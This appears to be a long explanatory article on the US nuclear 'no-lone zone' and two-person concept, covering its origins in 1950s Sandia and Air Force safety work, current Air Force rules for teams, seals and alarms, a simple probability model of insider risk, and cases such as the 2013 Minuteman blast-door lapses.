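# The No-Lone Zone: Nuclear Security's Rule Against Solitary Access

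## What the rule forbids and why it was adopted

A no-lone zone is an area where at least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is inside. The US armed forces set up these zones around nuclear weapons, the systems that deliver them, and critical components. Critical components are parts, code devices and software that officials have designated as able to affect a weapon's safety or control. The rule exists because a person alone with a weapon could tamper with it, and insiders are best placed to do so because they have a badge and a reason to be in the room.

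The no-lone zone applies a wider rule to a physical area. The US military now calls this rule the two-person concept and used to call it the two-man rule. Under the U.S. Air Force (2020) definition, no lone individual may have access to a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component, so that no tampering, damage or unauthorized act can go undetected. Each member of the pair must be certified under a personnel reliability program (the screening and continuing observation of people who work with nuclear weapons), know the task, and be able to spot a wrong step promptly. The Air Force also requires personnel to report a violation as soon as a lone individual in a no-lone zone has had the opportunity to tamper, even if that individual touched nothing.

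### Presence, acts and secrets

People often confuse this rule with two other controls that also involve a pair. A no-lone zone requires two people in a space, but one of them may do all the work while the other watches. With launch keys, the act itself takes two people. The crew of a Titan II missile, for example, had to turn two keys at the same moment in switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). Split knowledge means dividing a code or a lock combination so that no one person holds all of it, and it works even if the holders never meet.

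The U.S. Air Force uses a stricter form of split knowledge than usual, withholding the complete information from two-person teams as well as individuals. A related procedure, split-handling, applies where designers have deliberately spread a launch function over several components, and it prevents any one team from getting access to all of them. Both procedures guard against collusion between two people, which requiring a second person does not prevent.

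A designer who confuses these controls will leave security gaps. Two widely spaced keys prevent an officer alone in a launch room from launching by the ordinary route, but an hour alone gives the officer time to open a panel and look for a way around them. If two people stand in front of a switch that either can throw, one can shout or grab the other's arm, but perhaps too late. Dividing a code between two people does not stop either of them from tampering with the device that checks it.

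The two-person concept limits physical access to a weapon but not the authority to order its use. In the United States the president alone holds that authority, and Wellerstein (2016), in *The President and the Bomb*, argues that the whole command system exists to guarantee it. The president may consult advisers, but nobody else has to agree. Wellerstein traces the arrangement to 1945, when civilian leaders insisted that the bomb was a political weapon and took decisions about it away from the generals. On August 10 of that year, President Truman forbade further atomic bombing without his explicit permission. The officers who carry out a launch work under a two-man rule meant to ensure that they act only on a valid order, but they are not supposed to judge the order itself. In 1973 Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force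 later discharged him.

### Weapons that were always complete

In the first decade of the atomic age, physical separation provided much of the protection that the two-person concept provides now. The nuclear material sat in a capsule, apart from the rest of the bomb, and crews inserted it only when preparing a strike or, later, in flight. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), a history by an engineer who joined Sandia in 1957, the military commanded the storage sites, but a junior employee of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of the capsules. Releasing them took an order from the president to the commission's chairman. A saboteur who reached the rest of the bomb could at worst have set off its conventional explosive. With the capsule out, that explosion could not cause a nuclear one, according to a DoD (1986) review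 of weapon accidents.

Three changes in the middle and late 1950s removed this protection. Sandia Corporation, which engineered the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, describes their unrelated causes in *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961). To use nuclear material more efficiently, designers built it permanently into the weapon, a design known as the sealed pit. The armed services could no longer afford the crews and equipment to maintain a growing stockpile, so they asked for "wooden bombs" that needed almost no care. Faster Soviet delivery systems had cut the expected warning time, so commanders began to keep a good part of the stockpile on alert, ready for use within minutes. The first sealed-pit warhead, the W25 for a fighter-carried air-defense missile, entered production around the turn of 1957. From then on, Stevens writes, a weapon held everything it needed to detonate throughout its life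 in the stockpile, and nobody could draw a clear line between its peacetime and wartime states. By the end of the Eisenhower administration, the military had custody of about 90 percent of the weapons, according to Wellerstein's figures.

Donald Quarles, a former president of Sandia who was by then Secretary of the Air Force, was worried enough to have a board of officers investigate it. The board met under a Navy captain, William Klee, in February 1957, reviewed 14 sealed-pit projects and delivered 18 recommendations in under seven weeks. Some people at Sandia called the review nit-picking and "incredible what-iffing", but the laboratory then spent a year acting on the findings. Within two months of the board's report, the Air Force had set up a standing organization for nuclear safety, whose study group examined each weapon system as a whole, including the people.

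Two ideas from this group lead fairly directly to the two-person concept. One came from Lieutenant Colonel John W. Rawlings, who represented the Air Force's logistics command. He argued that hardware alone could not provide the extremely high level of safety that nuclear weapons needed, and that the disciplined behavior of military personnel had to be taken into account. Stevens attributes the idea to Rawlings secondhand, relying on Delfred Olson, Sandia's first member of the group, and adds that Rawlings's thinking was crucial to the creation of both the two-man rule and the military's first program for screening nuclear personnel.

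The other idea was a warning that came out of a briefing in January 1958, when Stevens, then a young project engineer, described the electrical system of a new missile warhead, the XW-49, to the group. His team thought the design very safe because the warhead stayed inert until it received two separate signals that a missile would send only in flight. The group was not reassured. It told its secretary to put a standard paragraph into the proceedings, warning that someone who knew the circuits and had "a handful of equipment, a little time, and the intent" could sabotage this warhead, like every other warhead the group had examined, and set it off at full yield. In the same paragraph, the group named physical security as the main deterrent.

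That last point relies on fences and guards, which keep strangers out, but a person who knows a warhead's circuits is very likely to be someone the guards let in. A second qualified person in the room is one way to protect against such an insider.

None of this was public. A few weeks later the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission issued a formal statement calling the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "so remote as to be negligible", which the newspaper article *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap* quoted. The statement does not contradict the earlier document, because it is about crashes and fires rather than sabotage. But a newspaper reader in 1958 would not have known that sabotage was a concern.

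### Sensors, switches and a RAND study

Stevens's supervisor at Sandia, Robert Peurifoy, did not want to rely on guards and sought a fix inside the warhead. He had Stevens fit the XW-49 with a pair of inertia switches that would hold the arming lines open until they detected a missile launch. By August 1959, the Air Force had received kits to retrofit these environmental sensing devices. Although the devices followed a warning about sabotage, Stevens said they were meant to prevent an unintentional act by friendly troops. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory had once watched a technician probe a warhead's connector with a volt-ohm meter, apparently running an unauthorized circuit test. Sandia staff called the devices "goofproofers", and the National Security Archive (2022) recounts that Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. A saboteur who knew the circuits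 could presumably have bypassed the switches, given enough time alone.

Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, the Air Force's think tank, took up the human side in a memorandum of October 15, 1958, *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. Its exact recommendations are somewhat unclear. Wellerstein's catalogue entry for the memorandum (2018) lists locks on the weapons and wider use of environmental sensors. Stevens credits Iklé with what may be the first proposal for a lock sealed inside the warhead, and with helping to bring about formal screening of people in sensitive posts. Neither mentions a second person, but Iklé recalled much later that his study called for two people always to be in charge of critical controls, as well as for coded locks. His recollection, reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), also says that before 1957 a single airman might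 sometimes have had access to a weapon.

He may well have been right, since two short descriptions could easily leave a recommendation out. Iklé also recalled that General Curtis LeMay heard about the study and ordered every one of its recommendations carried out, which is harder to accept. If coded locks were among them, the order was carried out very slowly, because Washington did not order such locks until 1962, and one major class of missile went without them until 1977.

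Strategic Air Command's bombers got a two-person control in 1959. Sandia had found that an airman could arm a bomb with two simple switching operations on the existing control box. Its engineers proposed another switch, elsewhere in the cockpit but in series with the first, so that a second responsible crew member would have to confirm the intent to release a weapon. Crews called it the War-Peace Switch. (Stevens gives its designation as T-280; the National Security Archive corrects this to T-380.) Stevens describes its main purpose as preventing inadvertent release. Like the Titan II keys, the switch controlled an act, and it did not restrict who could be alone with a bomb on the ground.

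In June 1960 the Department of Defense turned the lessons of these years into a directive with four safety standards. It required "positive measures", a notion that Olson also credited to Rawlings, to do the following:

- keep weapons in accidents, and weapons that crews jettison, from producing a nuclear yield;
- prevent deliberate arming, launching, firing or release without war orders or direction from competent authority;
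- prevent the same things from happening inadvertently;
- ensure adequate security.

The standards set goals without specifying how to meet them, so they don't mention two people. The two-man rule was one of the measures the services used to try to meet them. The Air Force still writes its weapon safety rules to satisfy four such standards, now under the heading of nuclear surety, which covers safety, security and control.

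### When the rule began

The clearest early statement of the rule, "no single individual allowed access to a weapon", is in a classified Sandia Corporation report of October 1961, which Olson drafted and Stevens finished. The report lists the rule among administrative procedures already in use, alongside safety wires, seals on critical switches and authentication by more than one man. The National Security Archive, which obtained the report's release, describes the rule as a recommendation, but it is not among the report's 13 numbered recommendations.

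The two-person concept cannot have originated in the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, although the Air Force has said it did. Sandia's engineers were describing the rule as current practice a year earlier, and the second crew member's switch was older still. The crisis may have led commanders to tighten the rule or apply it more widely. If Iklé correctly remembered lone airmen before 1957, the rule took hold between that year and the autumn of 1961, perhaps at different times in different commands.

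The name "no-lone zone" is harder to date. Sandia used the terms "two-man rule" and "two-man concept" in 1961. A U.S. Air Force instruction of April 2013 uses "no-lone zone" in its paragraph on violations. The phrase is surely older than that, but it is unclear who coined it or when.

### Allied bases and coded locks

Sandia Corporation did not think the two-man rule was enough. In its report, Sandia treated the rule mainly as a defense against human error and warned that the same procedures were less sure to stop someone at the weapon who wanted to set it off. The cases it considered were a crew acting on faulty local intelligence or misreading a nearby nuclear accident, enemy sabotage, a psychotic episode, and a takeover of weapons deployed with non-US forces.

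Several of its recommendations match the ingredients in the 1958 warning. To limit what a saboteur could learn, it included Stevens's proposal to remove circuit details from manuals and training courses, since troops in the field now replaced whole components instead of repairing them. To increase the equipment and time a saboteur would need, it recommended research into tamper-resistant weapons, including ones that would disable themselves if someone broke in. The two-man rule also denies a saboteur unobserved time. Intent is the only ingredient that engineers cannot remove, so it was left to the screening programs.

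The worry about allied bases was the most concrete. Under NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements, allied aircraft stood on alert with US bombs. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) retells a story from Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory, who toured the European sites with members of Congress in late 1960. At one base, Agnew saw German fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear weapons and a young American soldier standing guard. Agnew asked him what he would do if the pilots came running out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The soldier was not sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs and "don't worry about it".

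Two-person control assumes that at least one of the pair will object to a wrong act and that the objection will be enough to stop it. A second sentry would therefore have helped very little against a squadron under other orders or a government that had decided to seize the weapons. Sandia's answer was a remotely operated coded switch in a critical circuit inside the warhead. Without the code, neither a bomb nor a missile's warhead would arm, and the missile's warhead could also destroy itself soon after launch. The report urged serious consideration of such systems for all weapons on ready alert and all weapons with non-US forces, but cautioned that an enemy might find a way to use the coded systems to disable a large part of the American arsenal. According to a partly censored passage near the end, where one man operates a weapon system (presumably a single-seat fighter) and there is no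 second person to watch him, a coded control might restore what the two-man concept was meant to achieve.

In 1962 the Kennedy administration ordered coded locks, now known as permissive action links, for US weapons in Europe. Burr says the motive was fear of unauthorized or accidental use there. Unlike a second person, a lock still works when everyone near the weapon agrees to use it. But Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer whom Burr quotes, says Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977. He also says two Minuteman crew members acting together could have composed a complete and valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force.

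## Setting up and running a no-lone zone

The working rules for a no-lone zone are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), an instruction that absorbed the service's separate 2013 rules on tampering. The instruction was amended in April 2022 and appears to be still in force, because the service's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) require commands to comply with it. It may soon be revised, because the Air Force reissued the policy directive above it, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), in January 2026.

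The Department of Defense sets the minimum for all the services. Its *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people during any operation with a nuclear weapon or with certain components that each service designates. The earlier *DoD General Nuclear Weapon System Safety Rules* (1996) mentioned only weapons. Both versions apply the rule to operations, but the Air Force also applies it to places, so it covers even someone who enters only to fix the lights.

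### Deciding what to protect and where to draw the line

Setting up a no-lone zone starts with listing what a lone person must not reach. Weapons and their delivery systems are always on the list, but officials must assess each component individually. U.S. Air Force officials consider a component critical if bypassing, activating or tampering with it could contribute to arming or launching a weapon, or to sending one to the wrong target. Critical components go on a central list of certified equipment.

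An object can gain or lose critical-component status. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022) treats a fighter as a critical component once personnel have made it ready for loading and have wired and sealed its switches, even before a bomb is loaded. The same fighter with training seals is not a critical component. Two-person control of a part may last from production to destruction or cover only part of that time. If control lapses, technicians have to verify the component again before it can go into an operational weapon system.

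The Air Force defines an exclusion area around a weapon, normally bounded by the walls, floor and ceiling of a structure or by a temporary barrier. Unless other safeguards are in place, anyone inside that area has access to the weapon, so a no-lone zone smaller than the exclusion area could leave someone with access but not covered by the rule. Units mark the zone clearly at its internal entry points so that people know where it begins. They put no signs on the outside, because those would help an attacker identify the building.

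A physical boundary does not stop someone from reaching a component through a network. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) rewrote the last of the four surety standards, which had required only adequate security, to cover unauthorized access "by physical or digital means". The change takes effect once the services have revised their own rules.

### Choosing the team

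Anyone who counts toward the two needs the commander's authorization, and a supervisor must verify that the person meets five requirements. The U.S. Air Force lists the requirements without explaining them, but the reasons are fairly clear:

- Certification under the personnel reliability program. A watcher who is dishonest, ill or drunk offers little protection.
- Knowledge of the surety requirements of the task. Without it, a watcher cannot tell a harmless shortcut from a dangerous one.
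- Ability to detect a wrong act promptly. A trustworthy clerk who had never seen a warhead opened could watch a saboteur at work and notice nothing.
- Completed training in nuclear surety. Team members have to know what counts as a violation and what to do about it.
- Designation for the task. Otherwise any certified person on the base could join a job that was none of their business.

The instructor-led training is repeated every 15 months. It ends in a closed-book test of at least 20 questions with a pass mark of 80 percent. Anyone who fails must retrain and pass a different test before doing nuclear work.

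Reliability screening continues for as long as a person does such work. According to the Department of Defense, it applies to people who control access to weapons as well as those who handle them, so a guard at the door needs it too. The program depends a good deal on personnel reporting colleagues and themselves. Air Force personnel must immediately identify an unreliable colleague to a supervisor, a certifying official or the commander, and must also report medical or other problems that could affect their own fitness for a task.

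Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team. Interim status presumably means that part of the screening is unfinished, so neither member would have passed all of it. The rule implies that someone with interim certification may work with a fully certified colleague.

Some people cannot serve on a team because of what they know. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information about how someone could deliberately cause an unauthorized nuclear detonation, including ways around a weapon's safeguards. The Department of Defense bars anyone with Sigma 14 access from a team that could reach a weapon, and the services must keep track of who has that access. The Air Force also bars people with a certain personnel code. The code is explained in its instruction on unauthorized-launch studies, so these people have presumably worked on such studies.

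The reasoning matches the 1958 warning about the XW-49 warhead. A person with Sigma 14 access already has the knowledge needed for sabotage, and a place on the team would give them the time. The general rules don't seem to stop such a person from entering as an escorted visitor.

### Briefing people and letting them in

Everyone who enters gets a briefing first. For a working team, the U.S. Air Force requires the briefing to cover an outline of the operation, the location of the no-lone zones and of the weapons or critical components inside them, radiation and emergency procedures, and the two-person concept itself. The outline serves security as well as safety, because someone watching a teammate cannot recognize a departure from the plan without knowing the plan. Visitors get a shorter briefing on precautions, escorts and emergency procedures, which need not include the location of the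 critical components.

The people who control entry are also subject to the two-person concept, but they cannot form a team with anyone inside. Otherwise, a technician might go in alone and count the guard at the door as a partner, even though the guard would be watching the door and would see little or nothing of the work.

An unqualified visitor may enter only to perform a specific task, and only with an escort of two team members. The visitor cannot recognize a wrong act, so a single escort who wanted to tamper with something would in effect be alone. Two escorts can watch each other as well as the visitor.

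Each extra person in a weapon operation can watch the others but is also another potential insider, so adding people is not an easy way to improve security. The Department of Defense requires units to keep the number of people in any such operation to the minimum the work needs.

### Keeping watch

Team members must immediately try to stop a wrong act. They must also maintain the two-person concept until authorized people relieve them or they have secured the weapon or component. They do not have to keep their eyes on each other constantly. Whether a violation has occurred depends on opportunity, which the U.S. Air Force defines as "the time and physical proximity needed to tamper with or damage" a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component.

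Suppose three certified technicians are servicing a missile guidance set in a maintenance bay, and one goes to a lavatory inside the zone. This is not a violation as long as the lavatory gives no access to the guidance set and the other two know where the third is and why. The two who remain are still watching the guidance set and each other.

Now suppose that only A and B came. If B goes to the lavatory, A stays in the work area alone with the guidance set. If B is away long enough for A to tamper with it, they must report a violation.

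Finally, suppose B has to crawl behind a rack, where only one person fits, to disconnect a cable. The Air Force allows a team member to be briefly out of sight for a specific task if constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. Such a momentary breach is not a violation if neither A nor B had the opportunity to do anything wrong. If B also had several minutes at an open panel of the guidance set while behind the rack, it would be hard to argue that there was no opportunity.

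These judgments are difficult because the Air Force sets no limit in seconds or feet. A team has to estimate how long tampering would take, but the people who know most about that probably have Sigma 14 access, which bars them from the team. The cautious course is to treat a doubtful case as a violation and report it.

Another choice is whether to watch the weapon or the person. Under an older Department of Defense manual, a person close to a weapon does not count as having access if either one has an escort or guard. Guarding the weapon takes the same number of watchers however many people come and go, and it works against someone who slipped in unnoticed. It suits a single object in an open bay but works badly if equipment blocks the view or the sensitive parts are spread over several rooms. An escort can follow a person around corners, but each additional visitor who works separately needs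 another escort, and escorts don't protect against someone who entered unnoticed. The Air Force's rules combine the two methods, with a protected zone for everyone and escorts for unqualified people.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) let one of the two officers in a Minuteman launch control center sleep on duty, an unusual arrangement that leaves only one person awake beside the launch equipment. Other protections make up for this. The launch panel and other sensitive equipment have numbered seals, which a two-person team inspects at every crew change. At least two control centers normally monitor each missile and can block a launch command. A launch command from a single center is delayed at least 30 minutes to give the other centers time to notice and stop it.

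Both officers must stay awake when one of these protections is missing. This applies if the seals on a component are in doubt, the blast door is not secured, only one center is in control, or someone has unlocked the container that holds the authenticators (used to check that an order is genuine). Both must also stay awake when there is a visitor. Visits by certain senior wing and squadron officers are exempt, but only if the officer has had no access to unauthorized-launch studies, does not know the current unlock codes, holds reliability certification and is the squadron's only visitor at the time. The last condition presumably guards against two visitors acting together from different centers.

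### Securing an empty zone

When the team leaves, locks, alarms and seals must protect the zone. For critical components in storage, the U.S. Air Force requires a reinforced concrete vault or an approved container inside a no-lone zone. Every entrance has either two padlocks that no individual can open alone or one lock that needs two separate combinations. This arrangement, called split knowledge, means the next visit must begin with two people.

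The storage area also has motion detectors and detectors on the doors, in case someone breaks in without opening the locks. Together they must cover every opening larger than 96 square inches, slightly more than a sheet of letter paper. The detectors report independently to a distant post, so a person at the vault cannot silence the alarm by switching off a local panel. The post is staffed around the clock, and at least one person there concentrates on physical security. The circuits also detect tampering with the alarm lines.

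Wire seals show whether someone has opened or moved something. One kind is soft metal crimped with a controlled die that leaves a distinctive mark. The other locks itself irreversibly and has a serial number or other unique identifier. Only two-person teams may install seals and verify that they are intact. People who do not install seals keep the seals and dies, because an installer with a private supply could break a seal, do damage and fit a replacement. The Air Force allows these seals only inside no-lone zones, so they supplement the second person.

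For components in storage or transit, the Air Force can replace two-person control with tamper detection indicators, which the National Security Agency develops. It does not accept them if an operational code that cannot be overwritten has passed through a device. This is probably because an indicator reveals tampering only after it has happened. Technicians can still test or discard the part at that point, but the intruder may already have the code.

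### Exceptions and violations

There are two general kinds of exception. The safety rules for a particular weapon system may authorize one, or one may be made in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War-plan exercises do not count as emergencies. Even in a real emergency, the Department of Defense forbids anyone to use a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order, or to hand one to allied forces before an order permits it.

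The U.S. Air Force adds a narrow exception for maintenance at a launch control center. After personnel have removed all the critical components, one qualified person may monitor the door to the service-lift room, which has two combination locks. There are two ways to divide the combinations:

- The door monitor knows one and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also puts a numbered seal on the door and checks the number with people off the site when it applies the seal and when it breaks it. Seals arrive daily with the team, and no spares stay on site.
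- Members of the maintenance team divide both combinations between them, and the door monitor knows neither.

The additional seal makes sense in the first arrangement because the person sitting at the door is already halfway in.

Single-seat aircraft are the best-known exception because they have no room for a second person. The 1996 general rules named "alert fly" as a case where a specific safety rule could waive the requirement, and the U.S. Air Force still gives it as an example. The term is not defined there, but it presumably covers a pilot flying an alert aircraft alone. A pilot with only interim certification may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons.

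On the ground, the Air Force places other controls on the lone pilot. The switch a pilot uses to consent to nuclear release has a sealed guard. A two-person team checks the seals before and after any work in the cockpit, and after anyone tows the aircraft or runs its engines. During an engine run, a physical barrier must prevent an unauthorized takeoff.

A team reports any deviation to its supervisor immediately. If a seal is broken or shows signs of tampering, the unit keeps control of the system, investigates, checks the weapon system and reseals it only if it is sound. A seal broken by accident during authorized work needs no mishap report. Critical components that a unit has stored improperly lose their certification unless the investigation positively rules out tampering. The U.S. Air Force instruction, as first issued in 2020, also warned service members that breaking the two-person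 rules was an offense under military law.

### From "cannot" to "minimize and detect"

The U.S. Air Force now claims less for the two-person concept than it once did. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) stated that the concept was meant to guarantee that someone alone "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The current instruction describes it as designed "to minimize and detect opportunities" for a lone individual to do so. The newer wording implies that people will sometimes be alone with a weapon despite the rule, and that part of the job is to detect when this happens.

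The concession is mostly a change in wording. The U.S. Air Force had the same five team requirements in 2013, and nearly the same allowances for lavatories and momentary breaches, so "cannot" was already too strong. The Defense Department's 2024 instruction is equally cautious, defining "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event, without absolute assurance that it will not occur.

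The newer aim fits better with the duty to report because it includes detecting opportunities for wrong acts as well as stopping the acts. A lapse in which nobody touched anything would hardly matter if stopping wrong acts were the only goal. But when detection is also a goal, a team that keeps quiet about such a lapse defeats the control, because nobody will go back and check the weapon.

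## How much a second person protects against an insider

Fences and background checks do little to stop someone who passes every check and later decides to do harm. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan write that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They also cite a US regulator's count of 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most apparently by insiders.

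A partner may notice a wrong act and be able to stop it. A partner who is too late to stop it can still tell investigators which weapon to check and whom to question. Some insiders won't try anything while someone is watching. The partner also catches honest mistakes, which are surely far more common than sabotage.

No public data measure how many attempts the rule has prevented. An insider who decides not to act leaves no trace, and a military that caught an insider would probably classify the report. The case for the rule therefore rests on reasoning about how pairs fail and on a few incidents, most of which happened outside no-lone zones.

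### A simple model

This model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs. Let q be the chance that any one person entering a zone is willing to do harm on that visit. Let m be the chance that an honest partner misses the harmful act or fails to stop it. If people enter alone, the risk per entry is q. If they enter in pairs, harm can happen in two ways: both people are willing, or exactly one is willing and the other fails to stop it. Adding the two probabilities gives the paired risk:

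q² + 2q(1 − q)m

The formula assumes that the partners are independent of each other, that two willing people always cooperate, and that a partner's presence deters nobody.

Suppose q is 0.2 percent and m is 10 percent. The risk falls from 0.2 percent for a lone person to about 0.04 percent for a pair, a fivefold cut. Collusion accounts for only about 1 percent of what remains. Nearly all the rest comes from honest partners who were inattentive, too slow or unable to intervene. The result changes a great deal with m:

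| Chance that an honest partner fails (m) | Risk per paired entry | Compared with one person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004% | 500 times lower |
| 1% | 0.004% | about 46 times lower |
| 10% | 0.04% | 5 times lower |
| 25% | 0.1% | half |
| 50% | 0.2% | the same |
| 75% | 0.3% | 1.5 times higher |

At m = 50 percent, the formula equals q, the risk with one person, for any value of q. Two people roughly double the chance that a willing insider is present, and a partner who fails half the time only cancels out that extra risk. If q is small and m is not tiny, pairing multiplies the risk by about 2m. Better screening lowers the risk for both lone people and pairs, but the benefit of adding a partner depends almost entirely on how well the partner watches.

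A second person helps more against honest mistakes. If one person does the work and the other only watches, the watcher adds hardly any new mistakes. A watcher who misses 10 percent of the worker's mistakes cuts the number that get through tenfold, and even one who misses half cuts it by half. This fits Sandia's view in 1961 that the two-man rule was mainly a defense against human error.

The value of m also depends on the kind of harm. If the second person notices tampering a minute late, specialists may still be able to find and repair it, but a minute is too late if the insider has copied a code or thrown a switch.

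If deterrence made half of all willing insiders give up whenever they had an honest partner, the risk at m = 10 percent would halve again, to about 0.02 percent. With that much deterrence, the risk would be no higher than for a lone person even if the partner never noticed anything. But insiders respond to how alert they think a partner is, and they have time to find out. Bunn once visited a Russian institute where staff turned off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors outside a vault every Thursday, because work next door kept setting it off. Anyone planning a theft there would have chosen a Thursday, and an insider in a no-lone zone can similarly wait for a shift with a tired or careless partner.

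### When both partners are compromised

Collusion looks negligible only because the model treats partners as independent. Let c be the chance that a willing insider's partner is also willing. If partners are independent, c equals q, or 0.2 percent. If c is 10 percent, the paired risk rises from 0.04 percent to about 0.056 percent, and collusion accounts for more than a third of it. If c is 100 percent, the second person gives no protection.

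c is likely to be well above q. People who choose their own partners tend to choose friends, and friends may share a grievance or a need for money. An insider can also recruit others. In one database of crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10 percent were conspiracies of insiders. This shows that insiders find each other far more often than chance would suggest, though it is not an estimate of c, because it is a share of crimes and most of the sites presumably had no two-person rule. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries with weapons-usable material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities had already tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

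A single event can also turn two people at once. In June 1984 Indira Gandhi, the prime minister of India, ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Officials suggested moving the Sikh members of her bodyguard to the outer perimeter, but she refused for political reasons. That October two of them killed her. One was a longtime bodyguard and her favorite, and the other had joined recently.

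The closest thing to a direct test of two-person control in Bunn and Sagan's collection is the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Northern Ireland. The bank's vault would open only if two managers worked together. Thieves took both managers' families hostage and made the managers help them steal £26 million. (Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with being a willing participant, and a court acquitted him.) No screening program could have predicted this, because the managers were not disloyal before the thieves arrived at their homes. The thieves could defeat the two-person control without finding two corruptible people, as long as they knew which two could open the vault.

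Assigning partners at random and at short notice makes it harder for friends to pair up and for a kidnapper to know which families to seize. It works less well at a small site, which may have only a handful of qualified people. Partners who hardly know each other are also less likely to notice when one of them behaves oddly.

### When a partner fails to notice or object

A partner in a no-lone zone may never see an act of sabotage in a whole career, which makes it hard to stay alert for one. The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee is an extreme example of lost alertness, although it involved outsiders. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences and set off several detectors, but the guards had grown used to false alarms, which a new system was producing at ten times the old rate. According to Bunn and Sagan, guards inside the building heard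 the protesters hammering on the wall before dawn and assumed it was construction work.

Short lapses matter because tampering can be quick. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which researchers defeated all 120 types of security seal they tested, using materials from hardware stores and taking about five minutes on average. The usual inspections did not detect the tampering. Seals on nuclear weapons may be better, but the finding gives a rough idea of how long an insider would need to be left alone.

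A partner may also notice suspicious behavior and not report it. Sharif Mobley, whom Yemeni authorities arrested in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda, had earlier worked at five US nuclear power plants. He had called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required coworkers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. Mobley had no access to the plants' vital areas, so this was a failure of reporting rather than of a two-person team. But the same reluctance would weaken a team, because friendship, union solidarity and family ties make it harder to report a colleague.

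Two 2013 cases in the US missile force are closer to the rule itself. The Associated Press reported in *Air Force Officers Trusted With Nuke Launch Keys Left Blast Door Open* that launch crews had twice that year left the heavy door of their underground control center open while one officer slept. In April, at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, an officer left the door open to receive a food delivery, according to *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept* (Starr, 2013). In May, at Malmstrom in Montana, a maintenance worker came in, found the deputy commander asleep with the door open, and reported it.

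The officers could take turns sleeping, but the Air Force's missile safety rules required both to be "awake and capable of detecting an unauthorized act" if the blast door was open or anyone other than the crew was inside. The same two conditions already appeared in the Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996). At Malmstrom the crew apparently broke both, since the maintenance worker was inside while the deputy slept. Either crew could have complied by waking the sleeping officer. The current Air Force rules are slightly stricter about the door. Before one officer can sleep, the crew must close it and also extend its pins or engage its latch.

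The Air Force said that neither case compromised the missiles, because other safeguards were in place. An intruder would have had to get past the guarded building above ground and the elevator before reaching the door. That is a fair point about the danger on those two days, but the cases are more worrying as evidence of how pairs behave. These officers would presumably never have agreed to sabotage a missile, yet they tolerated a shortcut that saved a colleague from getting up. At Malmstrom, a third person had to report the violation, and the deputy at first denied it. She later confessed and said that her commander had encouraged her to lie. A junior partner whose career depends on a senior one will find it hard to object, so a difference in rank probably raises m.

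Nobody knows how common such lapses were. An Air Force spokesman said that these were the only disciplinary cases over blast doors in at least two years. But officials familiar with the missile force told the Associated Press that many more violations had gone undetected, and one of the Minot officers admitted to "a few" others. The number of reported violations is a poor measure of how well a pair is watching, because the members of a unit with no reports may be following the rule or may be covering for each other.

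### Whether more people would help

If one watcher is unreliable, adding another seems an obvious remedy. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against relying on this after the September 11 attacks, when many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, sets out his three reasons:

- Common-mode error. An added component can bring down the whole system. An extra aircraft engine is a useful spare, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. In the same way, an added guard could be the insider.
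- Social shirking. People make less effort when they expect someone else to act.
- Overcompensation. People who feel well protected may take more risks.

The simple model's break-even point at m = 50 percent is a small example of common-mode error. The danger is real, since guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in the database that Bunn and Sagan cite.

Shirking matters most when a third person is added. In the simple model, if each honest watcher still fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, the risk is about 0.006 percent for a team of three, compared with 0.04 percent for a pair. But if having company makes each watcher less careful, the gain shrinks quickly, and it disappears once each one fails about 26 percent of the time.

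Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other's performance but disputed how much. In Sagan's numerical example, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn thought it more plausible that each additional guard would multiply every guard's effectiveness by some fraction, such as 0.85. The force's overall effectiveness then rises well above Sagan's peak and never collapses. Bunn noted that no public data show how strong these effects are, and suggested measuring them in mock attacks.

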